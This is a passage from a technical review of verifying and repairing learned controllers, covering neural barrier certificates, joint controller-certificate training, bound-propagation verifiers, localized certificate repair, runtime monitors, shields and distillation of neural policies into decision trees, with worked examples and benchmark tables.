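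A verified control barrier function therefore makes a system safe only if something enforces its condition. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels, 2025) describes the usual method, which solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find the action closest to the existing controller's choice that still meets the condition. At 14 m, this replaces coasting with braking at about 0.91 m/s² if c = 0, or 1.85 m/s² if c = 0.25. The controller's behaviour stays the same wherever it already met the condition, but the optimisation, like a shield, has to run for as long as the system does. Joint training instead aims for a controller that meets the condition by itself.

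### Training both networks

*Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) describes a method that learns both the controller and the certificate as neural networks, without an initial guess for either. A typical loss for such training has one term per condition:

- for sampled initial states, max(0, B(x) + ε)
- for sampled unsafe states, max(0, ε − B(x))
- for sampled states with B(x) ≤ 0, max(0, B(f(x, π(x))) − c × B(x) + ε)

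The small margin ε leaves room for error between the samples. Only the step term depends on the controller, and its gradient can update both networks, either by changing B or by changing the action so that the next state has a lower value of B. A verifier then searches for violations as in the usual CEGIS loop, except that each counterexample is used to retrain both networks.

In the small example, suppose B is x² − 1, c is 0.25 and training changes only k. The counterexample at 0.9 gives a step loss of 0.87 for k = −0.5, ignoring ε. Raising k lowers this loss, which reaches zero at k ≈ −0.08. The verifier then finds the worst remaining violation at x = 1, and correcting it raises k to 0. At k = 0 the state never changes, all three conditions hold and the loop ends with a proof. Training could not have succeeded by keeping k at −0.5 and changing only B.

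Letting the controller change can only add solutions, because every certificate for the original controller is still available. A changed controller may also allow a simpler certificate that is easier to verify. But the search can become harder, because training has to adjust two networks whose errors affect each other. Training may also change a controller that was already safe when only the certificate needed fixing.

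The example's solution, k = 0, is provably safe but useless if the controller's task is to bring x to zero. None of the three loss terms rewards performance, so the engineer has to add one that does. For a repair, this could be a penalty on the difference between π(x) and the original controller's action, with training starting from the original weights.

A certificate can also become trivial by covering almost no states. This cannot happen when the specification fixes the initial set, because B must be non-positive on all of it. When the region to certify is also learned, training can make B positive nearly everywhere, so the step condition applies to almost no states. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) prevents this with a penalty that applies whenever less than a chosen share of random samples lies inside the region.

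Shakhesi and colleagues point out that the states where B(x) ≤ 0 are unknown before training, so earlier methods for control barrier functions picked a region in advance and required every sample in it to meet the step condition. If that region includes losing states, no controller can satisfy this requirement. Shakhesi and colleagues instead apply the condition to selected samples and use a loss that encourages larger certified regions.

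### How a verifier checks a learned certificate

Several kinds of verifier can check the states between the samples.

**SMT solvers** (satisfiability modulo theories) look for numbers that satisfy a logical formula containing arithmetic. The engineer enters the negation of the certificate's conditions, so any solution is a counterexample, and a proof that there is no solution confirms the certificate. These solvers reason about the exact nonlinear formula. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025), Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues identify this exact reasoning as a bottleneck that limits network size and the number of state variables. In their tutorial on alpha-beta-CROWN, Li and colleagues attribute the poor scaling partly to how little these solvers gain from graphics processors.

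**Enumeration of ReLU regions** works when B is a ReLU network, because its gradient is constant on each linear piece. For continuous motion, the verifier only has to check the pieces that the boundary B = 0 passes through, with extra checks where two pieces meet. Kranzlmüller and colleagues mention SEEV, a tool that uses this piecewise structure. The method avoids approximating the network, but it can be very slow for large networks and does not work for smooth activation functions such as tanh.

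**Bound propagation with branch and bound** is the box-splitting method of alpha-beta-CROWN from the previous section. The step condition applies only where B(x) ≤ 0, a region whose shape is curved and unknown, but alpha-beta-CROWN accepts only boxes. Li and colleagues therefore rewrite such conditions to cover the whole box. The verifier must prove that, for every x in the box, either B(x) > 0 or the step condition holds.

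Even plain interval arithmetic can verify the small example with k = 0.5 in this way. On the box from −2 to 2, the next value of B lies between −1 and 0, while 0.25 × B(x) lies between −0.25 and 0.75. Interval arithmetic bounds the two quantities separately, so it cannot rule out a violation of up to 0.25, and the verifier has to split the box. On the part from 0 to 1, the next value is at most −0.75, while 0.25 × B(x) is at least −0.25. On the part from 1 to 2, the next value is at most 0, and 0.25 × B(x) is at least 0. The condition therefore holds on both parts, and by symmetry on the negative half.

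alpha-beta-CROWN usually runs a gradient-based search for a counterexample first, then tries a single round of bounds on the whole box. If both are inconclusive, it starts splitting the box and keeps looking for counterexamples in the smaller boxes. It returns "unknown" if it runs out of time.

For continuous-time systems, the verifier must also bound the gradient of B, because the step condition multiplies this gradient by the dynamics. Vertovec and colleagues say that earlier branch-and-bound methods for control barrier functions worked only with ReLU networks, whose gradients are easy to compute. They extend linear bounds to the gradients of networks with other activation functions, then use linear functions to bound each product of gradient and dynamics from above and below. The method splits the state space further only where these bounds are too loose. They report verifying larger networks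 than SMT-based methods can.

For a control barrier function, the verifier must also show that a suitable action exists in every state. If the dynamics are linear in the action and time is continuous, the best action always lies at a corner of the permitted range, so a system with two actuators has only four candidates to check. In discrete time, the condition can be nonlinear in the action, as it is for the braking car, where B after one step contains b². Shakhesi and colleagues therefore search for the best action at the centre of each box and test whether that action works for the whole box. If it does not, they split the box. Their verifier never accepts an invalid function, but it may reject a valid one when the boxes reach their minimum size.

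### Training on the bounds themselves

Li and colleagues write that CEGIS for certificates often needs specially designed starting weights and may produce networks that are slow to verify. Training on individual counterexamples removes violations at those points but does not train the networks to have tight bounds. Their tutorial instead recommends including the verifier's bounds in the training loss, a method that some of them developed.

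Shi and colleagues use this approach to train controllers together with Lyapunov functions, which are closely related to barrier certificates. A Lyapunov function V is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else. It must also satisfy V(x(t+1)) ≤ (1 − κ) × V(x(t)), for some κ between 0 and 1, in every state where V is below a threshold ρ. A system that starts in this region converges to the target without leaving the region, so it never reaches an unsafe state outside it. The controller also cannot satisfy this condition by doing nothing, because V has to fall.

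One bound over the whole state space would be too loose for training, and a uniform grid would waste computation on easy areas. The method of Shi and colleagues, CT-BaB, therefore applies branch and bound during training:

1. It divides the state space into boxes, about 46,000 for a quadrotor model with six state variables.
2. It computes an upper bound on the violation in each box and trains both networks to push these bounds below zero. A further loss term penalises the worst actual violation that a gradient search can find in each box.
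3. After each pass through the data, it halves every box with a positive bound. It picks the dimension whose split gives the lowest loss.
4. When training ends, alpha-beta-CROWN verifies the final networks, with further splitting where necessary.

The quadrotor's training set grew to 29 million boxes. At the end, 95.6% of them needed no further splitting, and the verifier resolved the rest.

The table compares the results with a CEGIS method that Lujie Yang and colleagues published in 2024. The last column gives the certified region as a share of the state space considered, calculated from the published volumes. The verifier can start from the boxes created during training instead of the undivided state space.

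| System | State variables | Verification time, CEGIS | Verification time, CT-BaB | CT-BaB, starting from training boxes | Certified region compared with CEGIS | Share of state space certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 33 s | 12.4 s | 1.8 s | 2.1 times | 88% |
| Vehicle following a path, wide steering range | 2 | 39 s | 19.2 s | 3.0 s | 1.1 times | 58% |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 144 s | 49 s | 16.5 times | 1.0% |
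| Quadrotor with estimated state | 8 | 8.9 h | over 12 h | 0.8 h | 164 times | 0.1% |

The 80-fold and 11-fold speedups that Shi and colleagues report for the two quadrotors depend on reusing the boxes from training. Without this reuse, the speedup for the smaller quadrotor is about 27-fold, and verification of the larger one did not finish within 12 hours. Li and colleagues report a 5-fold speedup for a two-dimensional quadrotor. In each quadrotor case, CT-BaB also verified a much larger region, which is a harder task.

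Training often takes longer than with CEGIS. It took 1.5 hours for the smaller quadrotor and 2 hours for the larger one, although the total time for the larger one was still lower than with CEGIS. Shi and colleagues judge the controllers mainly by verification time and the size of the certified region, so their results do not show how much of an existing controller's behaviour such training would preserve.

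The shrinking shares in the last column show how quickly the problem gets harder. With eight variables, the final verification checked 2.7 billion boxes to certify a region covering about a thousandth of the state space. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the method has been tested only on systems with few variables.

### When a zero loss is a proof

Kranzlmüller and colleagues train with a loss that has three terms, one for each condition of the barrier certificate, and none can be negative. Each term uses a guaranteed bound over a whole set of states and is zero only if that bound proves the condition. When the total reaches zero, the certificate is valid without separate verification. With the loss in the section on reachable-set bounds, a low value did not rule out a collision, because progress towards the goal could offset the penalty for one.

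The start and unsafe terms each need one pass of a zonotope through the network. The step term is harder because the boundary B = 0 moves whenever the weights change. In every round, the method splits the state space and discards the parts that cannot contain the boundary. It then bounds the gradient of B and the dynamics on the remaining parts, and penalises any part where B might not be falling.

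Kranzlmüller and colleagues train only the certificate, for systems with fixed dynamics. They tested 13 such systems with two to nine variables, training on each from ten random sets of starting weights. The table compares some of their results with those of FOSSIL, a tool that uses CEGIS. The percentages show the share of runs that produced a valid certificate.

| Type of dynamics | Variables | Set-based training | FOSSIL |
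|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4 | 0.5 s, 100% | 9.9 s, 100% |
| Linear | 6 | 3.1 s, 100% | 12.2 s, 70% |
| Linear | 8 | 1.0 s, 100% | 47.7 s, 80% |
| Polynomial | 3 | 2.1 s, 100% | 0.5 s, 100% |
| Non-polynomial ("Exponential") | 2 | 19.0 s, 100% | 0.1 s, 100% |
| Non-polynomial ("Ratschan") | 9 | 1.1 s, 100% | 1.6 s, 100% |

Set-based training succeeded in every run on all 13 systems. FOSSIL was faster on four of them, although Kranzlmüller and colleagues call it consistently slower. On one of those four, set-based training took 190 times as long as FOSSIL. The slowest system had only two variables, so the number of variables is a poor predictor of difficulty here.

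The high success rate depends on good settings. On the three-variable polynomial system, one network never produced a certificate when the method enclosed the boundary coarsely, but always did with finer splitting. A certificate without nonlinear layers worked for the four-variable linear system but failed on the "Exponential" system even after 10,000 rounds of training.

### What the proof depends on

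Like any closed-loop proof, a certificate holds only for the modelled system, so any disturbances need an explicit limit. Suppose a gust in the small example with k = 0.5 can add any w with |w| ≤ w_max to the next state. The certificate x² − 1 with c = 0.25 remains valid as long as w_max is at most 0.5. Checking every possible w in a real-time optimisation would require infinitely many constraints, so Shakhesi and colleagues use a single constraint that requires the step condition to hold with a margin of at least L × w_max, where L is the Lipschitz constant of B over the certified region. Here L is 2 and the available margin is 0.75, so the test passes only for w_max up to 0.375. The test is sound but excludes a quarter of the disturbance range that the certificate can tolerate. For Lyapunov functions, Li and colleagues describe adding the disturbance to the verifier's inputs, which avoids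 this loss but gives the verifier more dimensions to split.

*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) uses recorded single steps of the system instead of a model of the dynamics. Each step consists of a state, an action and the next state. The method connects the sampled states into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and makes B linear on each one. The step condition must hold at the corners with a margin equal to the product of a limit on the slope of B, the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics and the size of the triangle. This margin ensures that the condition also holds at the unsampled states. Denser data makes the triangles smaller, which reduces the margin and allows a less cautious certificate.

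The proof now depends on the Lipschitz constant instead of a model. Strong and colleagues assume this constant is known and suggest estimating it from data. If the estimate is too low, the certificate may be wrong. Their tests cover only two-dimensional systems, and the amount of data needed to fill a space with small triangles grows quickly with the number of dimensions.

Most of these proofs also assume that the controller receives the exact state. If it receives only an estimate, the proof must include the estimation error as part of the state, with its own dynamics and limits. Shi and colleagues did this for the eight-variable quadrotor. They searched a much smaller range of positions, angles and speeds than for the quadrotor with a known state, but certified a smaller share of that range, and verification took almost 60 times as long.

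## Repairing a certificate when the surroundings change

A barrier certificate covers only the unsafe states that the engineer listed before training. If a new obstacle appears after deployment, such as a rockfall on a driverless mining vehicle's daily route, the proof may no longer hold and the controller may behave unsafely.

In the small system from the previous section, the controller halves the state at every step and the certificate is B(x) = x² − 1. Suppose the system starts between 0.8 and 1, and a new obstacle occupies the states from 0.4 to 0.5. The old proof fails because B is negative on the obstacle, where it should be positive. The controller is also unsafe, since it moves every starting state into the obstacle in one step.

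The obstacle may affect only a small part of the state space, so the engineer may not need to train a new controller and certificate from scratch. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues repair the controller and certificate only around the obstacle and keep the old ones everywhere else.

### A local certificate joined to the old one

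The method draws a box around the new obstacle. Inside the box, a local controller and a local certificate B_new replace the old ones. B_new must meet the usual barrier conditions there. The start condition now applies to every state where the system can enter the box, the unsafe condition applies to the new obstacle, and the step condition has its own factor c′.

The combined, piecewise certificate equals B outside the box and a × B_new inside it. The positive factor a does not affect the three conditions, but it helps to match the two functions where the system crosses the edge of the box. Lv and colleagues check the crossings with two inequalities:

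entering: a × (highest B_new just after entry) ≤ c × (lowest B just before entry)

leaving: (highest B just after exit) ≤ a × c′ × (lowest B_new just before exit)

Suppose c and c′ are both 0.5, B is at least −0.8 just before entry, and B_new is at most −0.2 just after it. The first inequality becomes −0.2a ≤ −0.4, so a must be at least 2. If B_new is at least −0.4 just before exit and B is at most −0.6 just after it, the second inequality becomes −0.6 ≤ −0.2a, so a can be at most 3. Any value from 2 to 3 joins the certificates. If B could be as high as −0.3 just after exit, a could be at most 1.5, and no value would satisfy both inequalities.

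The system could still be safe in that case, because safety only requires that B_new is not positive on entry and B is not positive after exit. The inequalities can therefore reject a valid repair. The method also computes reachable sets to find the crossing states, and loose bounds on those sets can make the check fail too.

### Three stages of repair

The repair tries the smallest change first and moves to the next stage only if that fails.

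**Stage I** changes only the last layer of a certificate. It starts from an existing certificate, the template, and maps the new box onto the template's region so that the earlier layers still produce useful features. For example, subtracting 10 maps a box from 10 to 15 m onto a region from 0 to 5 m. The new last-layer weights w then come from a linear program, as in the last-layer network repairs described earlier:

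minimise the sum of all ξᵢ

subject to: Aw ≤ −b + ξ, ξ ≥ 0, |w₁| + |w₂| + … ≤ W

Each row of A expresses one barrier condition at one state, b holds safety margins, and ξᵢ is the amount by which condition i falls short. If the total shortfall is zero, B_new is a valid local certificate. This stage keeps the template's controller, so it can succeed only if that controller already avoids the obstacle.

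**Stage II** also changes the controller. It treats the total shortfall as a training loss, adjusts the controller's weights by gradient descent, and solves the linear program again after each adjustment. It stops when the shortfall reaches zero or the time runs out.

**Stage III** retrains both the controller and the certificate, but only inside the box.

A result from any stage still has to pass the check at the edge of the box.

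### From grid points to the whole box

The barrier conditions apply to infinitely many states, but the linear program needs a finite list of states. Lv and colleagues place a grid over the box so that every state lies within η of some grid point, and they require each condition to hold at the grid points with a margin. Suppose the value that must stay at or below zero can change by at most 4 per unit of distance, and η is 0.01. The value at any state then differs from the value at the nearest grid point by at most 0.04, so if it is −0.04 or lower at every grid point, it is at most zero everywhere in the box.

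For the step condition, the margin is:

W × L_φ × L_T × ( L_f × (1 + L_π) + c′ ) × η

The L terms are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate's features (L_φ), the map onto the template (L_T), the dynamics (L_f) and the controller (L_π). W is the linear program's limit on the last-layer weights. Without this limit, the solver could meet any fixed margin by scaling up the weights, but B_new would become steeper and need a larger margin.

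With W, L_T and L_f equal to 1, L_φ = 2, c′ = 0.5 and η = 0.01, a controller with L_π = 3 needs a margin of 0.09, and one with L_π = 10 needs 0.23. Steeper controllers are therefore harder to certify here too.

The grid removes the need for repeated rounds of counterexamples, but its number of points grows quickly with the number of state variables.

### Four benchmarks with five obstacles each

Lv and colleagues tested the repair on Mountain Car, a pendulum and two systems from nonlinear control, B1 and B2. They added five obstacles to each, one at a time, at random positions. They used each repaired certificate as the template for the next obstacle. For comparison, they retrained the controller and certificate from scratch, with a limit of two hours.

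| Benchmark | Retraining from scratch, first obstacle | Local repair, first obstacle | Local repair, each later obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 s | 68 s | 14–15 s |
| B2 | 1,310 s | 50 s | 11–54 s |
| Mountain Car | 1,114 s | 322 s | 28–29 s |
| Pendulum | Failed | 932 s | 83–86 s |

Local repair succeeded in all 20 cases. Retraining from scratch succeeded in only three and failed for every obstacle after the first. Raising its learning rate tenfold or a hundredfold made it fail in those three cases as well. Lv and colleagues report an average speedup of 17.3, which comes from these three cases, where local repair was 22, 26 and 3.5 times faster.

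Stage I alone was enough for 15 of the 20 obstacles. The median repair took 29 seconds, but the mean was 99 seconds because the first obstacles on Mountain Car and the pendulum needed Stage III. The slowest repair took more than 15 minutes, including four minutes in which Stage II ran without success.

The choice of template mattered a great deal on these two systems. When Lv and colleagues used the original certificate as the template, Stages I and II failed for all five obstacles. When they used a certificate from an earlier local repair, Stage I handled each later obstacle in 11 to 15 seconds, not counting the check at the edge.

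After five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2% lower than the original controller's. Part of this loss may be unavoidable, because any safe controller has to keep clear of the obstacles.

### How large the box must be

Lv and colleagues varied the margin between the third obstacle on each benchmark and the edge of the box. The table shows which stage succeeded and the repair time without the edge check.

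| Margin relative to the default | B1 | B2 | Mountain Car | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| 0.8 | Failed | Failed | 8 s (I) | 11 s (I) |
| 1.0 | 11 s (I) | 9 s (I) | 12 s (I) | 15 s (I) |
| 1.2 | 17 s (I) | 13 s (I) | 95 s (II) | 160 s (II) |
| 1.4 | 92 s (II) | 95 s (II) | 403 s (III only) | 863 s (III only) |

A small box can make repair impossible because the local controller takes over too late. For example, a car that needs 10 m to stop will still hit the obstacle if the box begins 9 m before it. A large box contains more grid points, and one set of last-layer weights has to meet the conditions at all of them.

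The default size is unclear. Lv and colleagues recommend doubling the obstacle's size in one passage, but in another they extend the box by twice the obstacle's width on every side, which makes it five times as wide.

In the small example, a box of that size runs from 0.2 to 0.7. The old controller moves the system from states between 0.8 and 1 directly into the obstacle, so the local controller never acts. A larger box would have to include the starting states, but the safety proof assumes that they lie outside the box. The method therefore cannot repair this system, although a controller that moves the system straight to zero would avoid the obstacle.

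### One repair or a permanent shield

Lv and colleagues compared their repair with the shield from *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024). Before each action, this shield predicts the next state and simulates a backup controller, such as one that brakes fully, from that state. It allows the action if the backup can still bring the system safely to rest.

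A simple shield hands control to a backup controller when the learned controller's next action would leave the backup unable to keep the robot safe. This may leave the robot stopped in front of an obstacle. The shield designed by Banerjee and colleagues instead searches several steps ahead for the actions that earn the most reward while still allowing the backup to keep the robot safe.

Lv and colleagues ran each system 200 times. With one obstacle, the shield's checks and interventions took 102 to 1,403 seconds in total, compared with 50 to 932 seconds for the repair. The repair is done only once, but the shield adds time to every run. If it adds the same amount each time, repair takes less total time after about 50 runs on B1 and 133 on the pendulum. Shielding is therefore the better choice for an obstacle that soon disappears, and Lv and colleagues claim an advantage for repair only when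 the change is lasting.

The repaired controllers also earned slightly higher rewards and succeeded in every run. With three obstacles, the shield succeeded in 97% of runs on B1 and 99% on B2. The failures are surprising because Banerjee and colleagues argue that their shield keeps the system safe as long as it starts in a state from which the backup works. Lv and colleagues neither explain the failures nor define success, so the failed runs may have missed the goal without a collision.

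### Repair from violations seen at run time

Localized repair needs a model of the dynamics. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) repair controllers without one, needing only to run the system and observe its states.

Their first monitor, CertPM, flags a state if it is unsafe or if the certificate B fails there. The certificate fails if B is positive or if its rate of increase per second exceeds its current distance below zero. For example, if B goes from −0.5 to −0.4 within 0.1 seconds, it is rising at 1 per second, above the limit of 0.5. The monitor flags this state even though it is safe and B is still negative.

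A second monitor, PredPM, estimates how soon the system could reach a violation, given a limit on its acceleration, and flags the state if that time is too short. Both monitors can therefore flag a mistake before it leads to a collision, rather than afterwards, as a monitor that checks only for unsafe states does.

The flagged states become training data. The repair retrains the controller and the certificate together on a loss with one term per barrier condition. If the controller is already good enough, the repair retrains only the certificate.

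Yu and colleagues tested this on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. All figures in the table are shares of flight time.

| Controller | Outside the unsafe states | Inside the certified region (B ≤ 0) | Step condition met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 93.99% | 87.03% | 45.38% |
| Repaired from unsafe states only | 96.61% | – | – |
| Repaired with CertPM | 99.13% | 100% | 90.66% |
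| Repaired with PredPM (three settings) | 98.67–99.09% | 100% | 90.11–91.67% |

CertPM used 548 flagged states to cut the time in unsafe states to about a seventh. The monitor that checked only for unsafe states collected 878 and reduced that time less. In a second test, on a ship whose controller was already almost perfectly safe, retraining only the certificate greatly reduced the number of certificate violations.

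Even so, the drone's repaired certificate failed the step condition about 9% of the time, so it proves nothing about the controller. A certificate with no observed violations would not be a proof either, because the monitor checks only the states the system visited. Yu and colleagues say that a repair could make the controller worse, although they never saw this happen. They recommend the method for controllers that are already safe at least 90% of the time.

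A monitor can give a formal guarantee if it has a model that bounds the system's motion. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) enclose all the states that the system could reach within a short time and verify the certificate only there. They argue that this requires far fewer points than a grid over the whole state space. At 100 points per dimension, a grid over six state variables has a trillion points, while a single trajectory needs only about 100.

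Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite with six state variables. For one certificate, verifying the whole state space was still unfinished after two hours. The monitor found violations from 5 of 323 starting states when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and from 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. Checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, and the satellite's controller acts every 100 milliseconds. But the guarantee requires every check to finish in time, and they report only averages. They leave repair based on these violations to future work.

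### What localized repair takes for granted

Lv and colleagues assume that a perception system supplies the obstacle's exact position and shape, and they exclude detection from their timings. If a sensor can be wrong by up to 0.2 m, the engineer can enlarge the obstacle by 0.2 m on every side. Enlarging the obstacle does not help if the sensor fails to detect it.

Like the other proofs, this one depends on the dynamics model and on Lipschitz constants that are not set too low. When there are several obstacles, the proof assumes that the system cannot jump from one box into another in a single step. Lv and colleagues suggest treating obstacles that are too close together as one large obstacle.

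Finally, the repair has to finish before the system reaches the obstacle, because the old certificate does not cover it. A vehicle moving at 10 m/s travels 290 m during the median repair and more than 9 km during the slowest. The repair times come from a workstation with a 32-core processor and a graphics card, which is more computing power than many vehicles carry.

A mining vehicle can stop and wait while its certificate is repaired, but an aircraft cannot. The engineer still has to add the place where the vehicle stopped to the specified initial set, because the new proof covers only journeys that begin in that set. A shield could protect the system during the repair, but Lv and colleagues did not test this combination.

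## Distilling neural controllers into decision trees

Most of the repairs described so far leave a neural network in control, and the engineer has to verify that network again. Another option is to train a decision tree to imitate the network, then verify and deploy the tree instead. This is distillation, like the training of smoother student networks described earlier.

### One fixed action per box

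A decision tree picks an action by applying yes-or-no tests to the state, usually whether one variable is at most some constant. Each path through the tree ends in a leaf, which holds one action or a simple formula for it. When all the tests have this form, the states that reach a given leaf form a box. As with ReachECO's grid controllers, the verifier looks up the action instead of bounding it.

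A tree for the braking car could have three leaves:

- If the distance is more than 20 m, coast.
- If it is more than 15 m but at most 20 m, brake at 2 m/s².
- If it is 15 m or less, brake at 5 m/s².

Suppose the car starts at 10 m/s, anywhere from 18 to 24 m from the obstacle. At each step, the verifier splits the current set of states at 15 and 20 m and moves each piece forward using the single action that applies to it.

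| Starting distance | After one step | After two steps | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–19.75 m | 13.25–15 m at 9 m/s | 9.375–11.125 m at 6.5 m/s | 4.2 m |
| 19.75–20 m | 15–15.25 m at 9 m/s | 10.75–11 m at 8 m/s | 6.4 m |
| 20–24 m | 15–19 m at 10 m/s | 10.25–14.25 m at 9 m/s | 8.1 m |

After two steps, every piece is closer than 15 m, so the car brakes fully from then on. In each piece, the car has enough room to stop, which completes the proof.

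### Why copying the teacher's runs is not enough

The simplest way to train such a tree is to fit it to recorded states and actions of the network, its teacher. But the recording contains only states that the teacher visits. Suppose the teacher brakes early and is never faster than 5 m/s at 12 m, where braking at 2 m/s² is enough. A tree that coasts slightly too long earlier may reach 12 m at 10 m/s and still brake at 2 m/s², as it learned to do there. Half a second later it is 7.25 m away at 9 m/s, which is too close to stop because it needs 8.1 m.

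Small errors can therefore grow. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard bound. If the student errs in a fraction ε of the teacher's states and each step costs at most 1, the student's extra cost over T steps can reach T²ε. With an error rate of 0.1% and 200 steps, the bound is 40, and the maximum total cost is 200.

DAgger, an algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, corrects this by letting the student drive. It records the states the student visits, labels each with the action the teacher would have taken, adds them to the training data and trains a new student. After a few rounds, the data includes the car at 12 m and 10 m/s. The label for this state helps only if the teacher acts well there, even though it never reaches the state by itself.

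DAgger's bound on the extra cost is u × T × ε, where ε is now the error rate on the states the student itself visits and u is the most a single wrong action can cost. If the student can recover from any mistake, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. If one mistake can forfeit all later reward, as in a crash, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

### VIPER: more weight on the states that matter

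Ordinary DAgger counts every disagreement with the teacher equally. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) constructs an example in which DAgger therefore prefers a student that copies the teacher in every state but one and earns no reward over a student that copies it in almost no state but earns nearly the full reward.

Their algorithm, VIPER, weights each state by how much a wrong action could cost there:

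weight(s) = V(s) − min over actions a of Q(s, a)

V(s) is the teacher's estimate of the total reward from state s. Q(s, a) is the total reward if the controller takes action a first and follows the teacher afterwards. Suppose V(s) is 50 at 14 m and 10 m/s, and coasting there leads to a crash and a reward of −100. The weight is then 50 − (−100) = 150. At 100 m, the best action might earn 60 and the worst 58, for a weight of 2.

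VIPER works as follows:

1. Run the teacher and record its states and actions.
2. Draw a new training set from all the recorded data, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its weight. The state at 14 m then appears about 75 times as often as the one at 100 m.
3. Fit a tree with CART, a standard algorithm that builds a tree one question at a time.
4. Run this tree, label the states it visits with the teacher's actions, and add them to the data.
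5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then return the tree that performs best in validation.

Resampling lets VIPER use CART unchanged, because an error in a heavily weighted state now counts many times. The last step matters because the newest tree may not be the best. The theory behind VIPER guarantees only that some student in the sequence is good, and it assumes a convex loss, which decision trees don't have.

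When a teacher provides only action probabilities and no Q-values, VIPER uses the log probabilities instead, so a state gets a high weight if the teacher almost never takes one of the actions there. This weight measures the teacher's confidence, which may not match how much a mistake would actually hurt performance.

Li and colleagues criticise VIPER because its added data includes states that the teacher might never encounter, and these still affect the tree's structure. They also object that its weights depend only on the worst action, so the tree learns to separate right actions from wrong ones without distinguishing a slightly worse action from a disastrous one. Their alternative scores every action by its expected loss and uses only the teacher's runs. They acknowledge that this objective alone works only for large trees, so for smaller ones they add a penalty for disagreeing with the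 teacher.

### What the Pong and cart-pole proofs cover

Bastani and colleagues extracted trees for four tasks, including cart-pole, a benchmark in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole, and half-cheetah, in which a simulated robot runs.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward | Property verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | Never loses, after a fix |
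| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | 200 | 200 | Pole stays up for 10 steps |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | Robustness at five states |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | None |

On Atari Pong, ordinary DAgger needed a tree of 7,967 nodes to get the same perfect score. Without a model of the game's dynamics, Bastani and colleagues could verify only how far a state can change before the tree's action changes, which took under 3 seconds per state. For a neural network playing the same game, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of five states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

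In toy Pong, which is simpler, a ball bounces off the walls and a paddle at the bottom has to catch it. The ball moves in straight lines and the tree takes a single action within each box-shaped region of states, so the closed loop is piecewise linear. Bastani and colleagues used an SMT solver to check that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument applies after each return, so the proof covers unlimited time.

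The first attempt to verify the tree failed, although the tree had earned a perfect score in 50 test games. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues found the region where the tree chose badly and added one question at the top of the tree to select a safer action there. The solver then proved that the tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle by one unit also worked. Each verification took less than 5 seconds.

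The original network did not have this fault, so distillation introduced it. Bastani and colleagues note that they cannot tell whether the network has other faults.

The cart-pole proof is much weaker. It covers only 10 steps of a 200-step task and replaces the true motion with a linear approximation. Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove that the pole returns to upright in a version of the task where the cart doesn't have to move right. Neither the network nor its tree had this property, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. A tree trained to imitate a model-based planner instead did have it. The proof for that tree covered starting states within 0.03 of the target in every variable and also used an approximation of the dynamics.

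### Longer proofs and repair of the tree

A controller that passes verification for 10 steps can still fail later. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) examined six cart-pole controllers with near-maximal reward. Three were VIPER trees, and the others came from SYMPOL, which trains trees directly by reinforcement learning. All six passed verification for 10 steps, but none passed for 200, and one could be verified for only 27. Some of the failed verifications could be false alarms, but simulation confirmed real failures in two of the VIPER trees. In one of those two, only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states led to a failure.

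Bastani and colleagues had repaired their Pong tree by hand and left automatic repair to later work. VESPA automates it with a loop of verification and retraining:

1. The verifier pushes boxes of states through the tree and the dynamics until one leaves the safe set.
2. VESPA traces the failing part of each box back along its recorded actions, by 10 steps for cart-pole.
3. Reinforcement learning continues to train the tree, with half the episodes starting in these earlier regions and half in the normal starting states.
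4. The new tree replaces the old one only if the verifier can prove it safe for at least as many steps.

König and colleagues compared VESPA with the same loop using only normal starting states. On Mountain Car, a run counted as proved if the car reached the hilltop within 200 steps from every starting position.

| Measure | Before repair | VESPA | Normal starts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: average number of steps proved safe | 63.8 | At least 92.7 | At least 85.2 |
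| Cart-pole: average reward (maximum 500) | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Mountain Car: runs proved | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Mountain Car: average reward | 84 | 92 | 92 |

On cart-pole, the controllers with longer proofs earned 15% less reward. König and colleagues suggest this is because training episodes ended at step 200, while the reward counts 500 steps. No cart-pole run produced a proof covering all 200 steps, and 40 of VESPA's 48 runs ended because the verifier ran out of memory. On Mountain Car, most of the improvement came from repeated retraining and verification, since the loop also succeeded in most runs without counterexamples.

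### Verifying a tree in continuous time

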